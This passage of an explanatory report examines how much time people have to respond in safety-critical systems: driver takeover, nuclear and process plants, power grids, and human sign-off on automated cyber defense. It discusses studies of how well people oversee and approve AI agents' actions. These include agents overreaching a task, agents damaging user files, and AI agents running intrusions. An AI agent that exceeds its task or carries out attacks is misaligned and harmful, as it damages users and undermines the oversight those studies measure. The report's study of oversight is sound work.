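| By 4 s | Escalates the request and adds a vibration or similar physical warning |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimum-risk maneuver if the driver has not taken over |

The car must normally wait at least 10 seconds for the driver to take over, a little longer than the 8 seconds within which an estimated 99 percent of alert drivers do so. If the driver does not respond in that time, the car begins a minimum-risk maneuver, in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 meters per second squared. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down.

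When the point where automation must end is known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before that point. At 130 kilometers per hour, it covers 361 meters in the first 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 meters per second squared, so the request must come at least 524 meters, or 19 seconds, ahead.

The 10 seconds do not apply in every emergency. After a severe failure, the car may start the minimum-risk maneuver immediately. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself, as hard as necessary.

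The car must also keep checking that the driver is available to take over. It must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also monitor the driver for signs of alertness, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and give a warning if it has detected fewer than two in the past 30 seconds. If the warning has no effect within 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. A driver who falls asleep could thus go 45 seconds without a request and 55 seconds before the car starts to stop, which is acceptable only because the car can drive safely in the meantime.

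### Nuclear plants

Nuclear safety analysts long used a fixed period, 10, 20 or 30 minutes depending on the country and the type of accident, during which they did not count anything operators did. The plant's automatic systems had to be sufficient until then. These conventions are simple to check and hard to manipulate, but they apply much the same period to pressing a button in the control room as to a complicated job elsewhere in the plant.

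The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, revised in 2019, and the NRC's NUREG-1852, published in 2007, require analysis, demonstration and a time margin. NUREG-1852 covers manual actions during fires and distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can show, in a realistic demonstration, that it can finish in the available time. It is reliable if enough time remains for slower crews and for conditions that a demonstration can't reproduce, such as real smoke or an unexpected equipment fault.

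An expert panel advising the NRC suggested that the available time should be about twice the demonstrated time. How much protection that gives depends on how much crews differ. Suppose response times follow the lognormal distribution from the alarm example at the start, with a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. If the demonstration crew's time is the median, doubling it is enough for 88 percent of responses. If that crew is faster than three-quarters of crews, doubling its time is enough for only 68 percent. With half the spread, doubling the median time would be enough for 99 percent. Timing only one crew doesn't show how much crews differ or whether that crew is typical.

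### Credit for an operator in a process plant

Chemical companies often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide how many safeguards a hazard needs. They estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply by the probability that each independent safeguard will fail.

An alarm and the operator who answers it commonly count as one safeguard with a failure probability of 0.1 if the operator has at least 10 minutes to respond. Companies usually require more time if somebody has to walk to a valve. They generally cannot claim a much lower failure probability, because most alarms are in the ordinary control system, where the international standard IEC 61511 caps the risk reduction from a safeguard at a factor of ten.

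Suppose a filling error would overflow a tank once every 10 years, and the company wants no more than one overflow every 10,000 years. An automatic shutoff that fails 1 time in 100 reduces the frequency to once every 1,000 years. The company can meet its target by assuming that, when the shutoff fails, the operator will respond in time to prevent the overflow 9 times in 10. Otherwise it has to buy a better shutoff or another safeguard, so it has a financial reason to believe that the operator will respond.

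The 0.1 failure probability also depends on conditions that may be absent in an accident. During the alarm flood at Milford Haven, the failure probability for an alarm that did not stand out was probably closer to 0.75. At Texas City, the operators had come to treat the tower's alarm as routine.

The British regulator requires major hazard sites to show evidence that their alarm systems support a reliable response. Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015), in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, argue that sites which only count alarms may be relying on "little more than assumption" in a serious upset. They propose checking each critical alarm against 35 statements about whether an operator can notice it, keep track of it, diagnose it, plan a response and act. A review takes about 15 minutes. It can expose a badly designed alarm, but it does not measure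 response times, so a site would still need drills to show that operators can respond soon enough.

### Power grids

A short circuit on a power line can damage equipment and destabilize the grid long before a person could read an alarm. Protective relays detect it and signal circuit breakers to disconnect the line, typically within about a tenth of a second. Other relays cut off blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls too far. In continental Europe, this load shedding starts at 49 hertz, compared with a normal frequency of 50. Engineers decide in advance when the relays will act by choosing their settings, and nobody approves each disconnection as it happens.

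A badly set relay can take away time that operators could have used. In the 2003 blackout, a relay disconnected the overloaded Sammis-Star line because the heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. The line could have carried the load for longer. The North American reliability standard PRC-023 now requires relay settings that do not interfere with operators' ability to take corrective action. Under one of its main criteria, a relay must not disconnect a line carrying up to 150 percent of its four-hour rating. Relays still act immediately on a real short circuit, but operators handle slower overloads.

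Automatic action can also fail. When the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed in 2025, automatic load shedding operated but could not stop the collapse.

### One example worked through

Where regulators let a person count as a safeguard, the soundest approach is to estimate the time budget, time people in realistic trials, add a margin, and automate the response or provide a safe fallback if the budget is too short for that margin. The tank example applies these steps, using the symbols from the time-budget condition and invented numbers.

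The level passes the alarm point 26 minutes before the tank overflows. The sensor and display take 1 minute to produce the alarm, so the time budget *B* is 25 minutes. In drills without warning, a typical crew takes these times:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm (*n*) | 1 min |
| Work out what it means (*u*) | 4 min |
| Choose an action (*c*) | 1 min |
| Walk to the valve and close it (*x*) | 6 min |
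| Flow stops (*e*) | 2 min |

The response takes 14 minutes in total, which is within the 25-minute budget, so it is feasible. To allow for slower crews, the company doubles the 12 minutes that depend on people but not the 2 minutes that depend on the valve. The new total is 26 minutes, 1 minute over the budget, so the company should not count the operator as a safeguard yet.

The company could set the alarm lower to gain time, although it might then sound during normal filling. It could install a valve that operators can close from the control room. If this cuts *x* from 6 minutes to 1, the total with the margin falls to 16 minutes. Or it could add an automatic shutoff and treat the operator as a backup. Asking the crew to hurry would be unsound, because they need the 4 minutes of diagnosis to avoid closing the wrong valve.

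### How much of this is judgment

The FAA presents its 3-second and 1-second reaction times as acceptable assumptions, without citing measurements. After the 737 MAX crashes, the NTSB criticized both the FAA's guidance and Boeing's assessment, and asked the FAA to re-examine the pilot responses it lets manufacturers assume.

The margin in a nuclear demonstration and the 0.1 in a process plant are also partly judgments. Some judgment is unavoidable, because nobody can run enough realistic emergencies to measure how one crew in a hundred will fail. The greater danger is that analysts work backward from the answer they need. If a design is safe only when an operator responds within 10 minutes, the easiest way to make it pass is to assume that the operator will. A fixed limit at least prevents this, which is a reason to keep one as a minimum even where companies run their own trials.

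A rule that does not rely on operators to act in the first 30 minutes still does not stop them from doing harm in that time, as the Three Mile Island crew did by cutting the emergency cooling.

Routine records can show whether people respond within the time a rule assumes, at least where they have to respond often enough to produce such records. Flight recorders capture every response to a collision-avoidance command. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add compliance indicators to its shared data dashboard in 2025, using the method that allows pilots 5 seconds to respond.

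## Human sign-off on machine-speed defense

Machine-speed defense is defensive action that software selects and can carry out in seconds or less. Security software may detect an attack and propose isolating a computer, disabling an account or cutting a network link, but it often has to wait for sign-off, a person's approval of the action. Nearly all of the delay is then the person's response time. Security teams are usually more cautious than the engineers who let a relay disconnect a power line without asking anyone, which they do because they choose its settings in advance.

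### Three time budgets

Attackers usually break into one computer and then move to others, where they can do more damage. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time between these steps breakout time. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, quotes its figures in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest breakout took 27 seconds. Attackers have also begun copying out data within 4 minutes. Response windows of 30 minutes, 5 minutes and 30 seconds cover this range.

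Software uses up a little of each window. The prototype in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) took a median of 6.33 seconds from the first warning to showing the analyst a recommendation with an explanation. It spent 60 percent of that time waiting for a language model to write the explanation. If detection is immediate and the alert takes 6 seconds, the windows shrink to 29 minutes 54 seconds, 4 minutes 54 seconds, and 24 seconds.

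The next table estimates how long an analyst needs. Only the time to judge the request comes from security work.

| Stage | Already watching | Busy with another task | Asleep, on call | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the request (*n*) | 2 s | 11 s | 10 min | Hospital alarms for the busy analyst; the others are assumptions |
| Find out what is going on (part of *u*) | 0 s | 12 s | 12 s | Driving |
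| Judge the request (rest of *u*, and *c*) | 2 min | 2 min | 2 min | Security work |
| Click, and the action takes effect (*x* and *e*) | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s | Assumption |
| Total | 2 min 7 s | 2 min 28 s | 12 min 17 s | |

Emergency department staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm their most severe alarms. Viewers of traffic clips needed 12 seconds to place the cars around them, and reading computer logs probably takes longer. Professional analysts spent roughly 2 minutes per suspicious email in a Microsoft trial described below.

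| The attack leaves | Already watching | Busy with another task | Asleep, on call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | In time | In time | In time, if the call wakes the analyst |
| 5 minutes | In time, but about 4 in 100 late | In time, but about 5 in 100 late | Too late |
| 30 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |

The late shares are based on an assumed lognormal distribution of judging times, with a spread of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, as in the alarm example at the start.

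An analyst who is already watching could respond within the 30-second window only by giving the request almost no thought. In one experiment, people took a median of 16 seconds to answer a bare approval prompt. Adding 2 seconds to notice the prompt and 5 for the action gives 23 seconds, just within the 24-second budget. Because 16 seconds is a median, about half of the answers would be late. People in that experiment also approved more than half of the unsafe requests.

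The 30-minute row is optimistic for many organizations. Hutchins points out that the security team often cannot isolate a machine or lock an account on its own. It declares an incident, and other departments then discuss what to do, which can take days. The average breakout time is only 29 minutes, measured from the break-in, not from the first alert.

### Requests in a queue

These totals assume the analyst has only one request to deal with. If each review takes 60 seconds, the queue formula used for alarms gives an average of 2 minutes per request at 30 requests an hour, and 10 minutes at 54. Under the same assumptions, 8 percent of requests take longer than 5 minutes at the lower rate and 61 percent at the higher one.

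To keep that share to 5 percent, a team could send one analyst at most about 24 requests an hour. The analyst would then have nothing to review 60 percent of the time, which a manager may find hard to justify. If reviews took 2 minutes, as in the Microsoft trial, each request at that rate would take an average of 10 minutes, including the wait before review.

An attack that spreads also produces requests in bursts. If software asks to isolate ten computers at once, the tenth waits 10 minutes even if the analyst was free when the burst began. The analyst could approve all ten together, but a mistake would then affect ten computers.

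### What people catch when they approve

Most of the recent data on approval comes from software agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code or sending email and ask a person before certain steps. Few of the participants were security analysts, but they had a similar task, which was to decide whether a proposed action was safe.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set, such as a rule to send an auditor only summary totals. Some volunteers saw a bare prompt, some a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and some the same facts with a short statement of the action's consequence.

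In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve every action spent about 8 seconds on each.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent and, in each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know which behavior the study was measuring.

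| Experiment | Time per decision | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, bare prompt | 16 s (median) | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 39 s (median) | 68% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 33 s (median) | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 8 s (mean) | 60% |
| Anthropic | Not reported | 14% |

People stopped the smallest share of bad requests where those requests were rarest, though the experiments differ in other ways too. Half of the requests were bad in the first experiment and more than a third in the second, but Anthropic's testers faced only one bad request in a whole session. A security analyst whose software is usually right is probably closer to Anthropic's testers than to the volunteers.

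More information helped in the first experiment but took more time. Volunteers who saw the consequence statement approved fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the log, though Hossain and colleagues could not rule out chance. Volunteers who saw the statement also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than those with the bare prompt, 86 percent compared with 92.

Repetition made people less careful. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. None of the three experiments varied how fast requests arrived, so they show the effect of many approvals but not of a growing queue.

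Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and published this result when it made the check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. The experiment also did not measure how often the check blocks harmless commands. Anthropic reports that its users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, which alone is weak evidence of carelessness because most commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they seem to examine some requests more closely than others.

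Evidence from outside the company also suggests that frequent prompts wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80 of the 105, the user had set the agent to go ahead without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

People also find it hard to tell when their own review is failing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the defect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and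 made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### The Microsoft trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

- *Control group*: saw the emails in random order, with no help.
- *Blind group*: saw the emails the agent had flagged first, without knowing about the agent.
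- *Aware group*: saw the same order along with the agent's verdicts and reasons.

The headline result, that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, is a calculation. It assumes that analysts never look at emails the agent calls harmless and that the agent is always right, as it was on the 93 emails in the sample. If 80 percent of the emails the agent flags are malicious, it finds 80 percent of the malicious ones, and malicious emails are somewhat more common, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

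In both cases, 83 percent of the gain came from skipping emails and only 17 percent from the verdicts and explanations. Over all 25 emails, the aware group took about 50 minutes and the control group 57, a difference that could be chance. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but nobody could open and judge 25 emails in under a minute.)

To find out whether analysts would notice the agent's mistakes, Bono gave it some false verdicts.

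| The agent's verdict | Aware analysts who got it wrong | Control analysts who got it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", but the email was harmless | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", but the email was malicious | 46% | 17% |

Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts, since those who saw them did about as well as the control group. But both groups were wrong about half the time, so requiring a person to approve action on those verdicts would have stopped only 46 percent of the wrong ones. False "not malicious" verdicts did mislead analysts, who missed almost three times as many of these attacks as the control group.

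Bono takes this as a reason not to show analysts emails that the agent classifies as harmless, because analysts would mostly agree with the agent. That saves time, but nobody checks those emails for missed attacks. Sign-off has the same gap, because the analyst sees only the actions that software proposes.

In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), defenders contained 32 of 73 attacks when a person reviewed every alert, with a median time of 28.7 minutes. When a language model acted alone in cases where it was confident, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the defenders contained only 17 attacks. The model had closed some real attacks as harmless. The simulation drew the human delays from an assumed distribution, so the 28.7 minutes is not a measurement of how long real people took.

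### When waiting pays

Waiting for a person pays as long as the expected cost of the wrong actions the person would stop exceeds the expected damage from the delay:

*q* × *s* × *C* > (1 − *q*) × *D* × *t*

Here *q* is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, *s* is the share of those wrong actions that the person stops, *C* is the cost of a wrong action, *D* is the damage a real attack does per minute, and *t* is the delay in minutes. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a similar criterion for choosing between a person and a machine, which weighs the misses and false alarms of each by their costs.

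Suppose 10 percent of proposed actions are wrong, the person stops 80 percent of these, a wrong action costs $100,000 and a real attack costs $1,000 a minute. Review then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × $100,000 = $8,000 per request, and each minute of delay costs 0.9 × $1,000 = $900. Review breaks even at a delay of $8,000 / $900, or about 9 minutes. If an analyst gets 30 requests an hour and takes 2 minutes on average to respond, waiting saves far more than it costs. At 54 requests an hour, the average response takes 10 minutes, and waiting costs more than it saves.

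An error rate of 10 percent is plausible, since the model in the simulation took 16 containment actions a day and 2 of them were wrong. Expecting people to stop 80 percent of wrong actions is at the high end. *SIR-Bench* (2026) says that experienced analysts typically reject 70 to 80 percent of false alarms under time pressure, but it cites operational data rather than an experiment. If people stop fewer wrong actions, the break-even delay falls quickly.

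| Share of wrong actions stopped | Where the share comes from | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The example | 8.9 min |
| 76% | Volunteers with a consequence statement | 8.4 min |
| 46% | Analysts in the Microsoft trial | 5.1 min |
| 14% | Anthropic's testers | 1.5 min |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 33 s |

The example also leaves out wrong vetoes. Suppose the person rejects 10 percent of the correct actions, and each rejection lets an attack run for another 30 minutes. That costs 0.9 × 0.1 × $30,000 = $2,700 per request and cuts the break-even delay from about 9 minutes to 6. In the trial, people stopped 46 percent of wrong verdicts and rejected 12 percent of correct ones. At those rates, the break-even delay is only a minute and a half.

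The cost of a wrong action matters just as much. Isolating one employee's laptop by mistake might cost $1,000, which puts the break-even delay at 5 seconds. Mistakenly cutting the network link to a factory might cost $1 million, which raises the break-even delay to almost an hour and a half.

The rule depends on damage growing steadily. If most of the damage comes when the attacker reaches a second computer, waiting does little harm unless it lasts past that moment, so the time budget is the better guide.

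### Four ways to involve a person

Besides sign-off, a company can use a veto window, or let software contain the attack reversibly and have a person review the containment later. It can also use pre-authorization, in which a person approves a class of actions in advance, under stated conditions.

The next table gives the average cost per request, using the numbers from the example. The veto window is 2 minutes. Pre-authorization covers only clear cases, in which 2 percent of actions are wrong instead of 10 percent. Wrong containment costs $100 a minute until somebody undoes it, up to $100,000. The reviewer always recognizes 80 percent of the wrong actions they get to in time, which is an optimistic assumption at the busier rate.

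| Arrangement | 30 requests an hour | 54 requests an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts alone, with no review | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Sign-off | $3,800 | $11,000 |
| Veto window | $6,700 | $10,300 |
| Pre-authorization, clear cases only | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Reversible containment, later review | $2,000 | $2,100 |

Requiring an analyst's sign-off works well when the analyst has time to spare, but it works worse than no review when the analyst is overloaded. Letting an action proceed unless the analyst vetoes it within a set window limits the delay, but at 54 requests an hour the analyst gets to only 18 percent of them before the window closes. If the analyst is asleep, the attack continues while the system waits for sign-off, whereas under a veto the action goes ahead unchecked.

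Containment with later review does well because a slow reviewer no longer gives the attacker more time. Most of its remaining cost comes from mistakes the reviewer misses. In practice, people would find many of these sooner, since employees who lose access usually complain. But the advantage depends entirely on being able to undo the action. Later review would save nothing if a wrong action did its full $100,000 of damage at once.

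For this reason, several writers want to divide actions by how easily they can be undone. *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One* (Badlani and Bansal, 2026) would let software gather information and sort alerts by itself but keep a person in charge of isolating production servers, revoking powerful accounts and blocking parts of a network. Badlani and Bansal, who work in security at the software companies Figma and Webflow, add that the same action can be easy to undo in one company and not in another. For example, revoking a login is much more serious if replacing it takes two days than if a system reissues it automatically.

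Hutchins would automate more than Badlani and Bansal would. He wants alerts that are rarely false, such as those for programs that steal stored passwords, to trigger an immediate quarantine of the computer and a lock on the account. He notes that a company can reconnect a computer but cannot undo a ransomware attack. They disagree partly about which number in the waiting rule to look at. Badlani and Bansal sort actions mainly by the harm a mistake would do, and Hutchins sorts alerts by how often they are wrong, but a company needs both numbers.

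Pre-authorization requires people to decide in advance, and they may not want to. One group in Yan's experiment set rules beforehand for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, leaving most decisions until the agent acted. When the agent asked, they approved 67 percent of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40 percent among people who had to approve everything. Yan recruited part of this group later, so the assignment was not fully random. Security teams that already write response plans may find it easier to decide in advance.

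Approval prompts could also show whether an action can be undone, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends after a study of software practitioners. An analyst could then spend less time on requests to isolate a laptop and more on those with lasting effects.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defense system had both sign-off and veto modes long before software agents. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if the operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that American Patriot units fired on 11 occasions during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and hit friendly aircraft on two of them, killing three people. John Hawley, an Army psychologist, led a review of the human factors behind both friendly-fire cases.

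The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of March 22. Its identification system had a fault unknown to its crew, so it sent no friendly signal. As it descended, its path matched the Patriot computer's very broad criteria for a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw what appeared to be a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

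The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains why that minute did not help. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but their training had not covered how to recognize false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

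The first case is less clear than the second. It may not have been a failed veto, because the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile, although Hawley implies that the units were operating in automatic mode.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the Patriot's seeker homed in on a US Navy F-18 instead.

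Commanders had added a human step, but the officer who took it either did not know or had forgotten what it would trigger. An operator could still have aborted the missile in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for not doing so. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight and doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. The general who requested the review described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

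A person with a veto needs time, a reason to doubt the machine, information that does not come from the machine, and a clear idea of what happens if they do nothing. The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot operators had a minute but little of the other three. A security analyst who has two minutes to veto an action and only the software's own explanation to go on is in a similar position.

As a remedy, the Air Force took over the authority to approve every Patriot launch, though according to Hawley, ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for that to work. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, also wanted operators to have more control, along with training that includes surprises. But MIT Technology Review quotes the board's finding that defending against a heavy missile attack would require the largely automatic design. Using that design was a mistake because the sky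 was full of friendly aircraft.

### Whether attacks really run at machine speed

In March 2026 Francis deSouza, Google Cloud's chief operating officer and head of security products, told a security conference that having a person approve many defensive steps is "just too slow when you have an agentic attack", meaning one run by AI agents. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* reports that Vodafone's security chief also doubted human approval as a long-term solution for large operations. PayPal's security chief said the company had already dropped human approval in some cases where it has high confidence. A research head at the security firm Checkmarx replied that most organizations are not mature enough to remove people, and the security chief of Nationwide, a British building society, would not let an agent lead its defense today.

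The measurements support deSouza for the 30-second window, but not for the 30-minute window if an analyst is available and can act without a meeting.

Hutchins calls "machine speed" marketing. Attacks were already automated in 2003, when the number of computers infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds. Vendors use the term for moving from one computer to the next, which criminals still mostly do by hand. Breakout times, which measure how long that step takes, were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, so Hutchins sees little evidence that AI is the cause. A defender who triages alerts faster gains little if the company then takes 30 minutes to act. Hutchins would rather make attacks harder, for example by storing passwords where an intruder cannot reach them.

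This argument about causes and remedies is strong, but approvers would still have no more time. An attack that breaks out in 27 seconds is too fast for sign-off whether a script or an AI agent runs it. The claim that AI-run attacks are rare may also become outdated. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes an espionage campaign, reported in November 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in at only four to six points. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face disclosed a breach that AI agents had carried out from start to finish, with thousands of separate actions. That month, the security company Sysdig published an analysis of another attack. According to Badlani and Bansal, an AI agent in that attack found a way around a failed login in 31 seconds.

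Hutchins also cites a test in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview took over an undefended network in only 3 of 10 attempts. But its success rate was still rising with more computing power, and newer models have since appeared.

Both sides would let software act alone in some cases. DeSouza objects to human approval of "a lot of" defensive processes, not all of them, and Hutchins wants instant quarantine for the clearest alerts. They differ mainly on whether defenders need AI for this or can use rules that most security products already include.

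Many of the people urging automation sell it. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, most of the experts work for security vendors or resellers, and the widely quoted breakout figures come from CrowdStrike, another vendor. They may still be right, but buyers should ask for error rates as well as speeds. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in critical security work.

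Fear of blame may also make analysts wait longer than they should under the waiting rule, even when they have all the time and information they need. Paul Nguyen, co-founder of the identity security company Permiso, told CRN that someone who takes down the chief executive's email worries about getting fired. An analyst may get the blame for a wrong action, while the whole company bears the harm from a delay.
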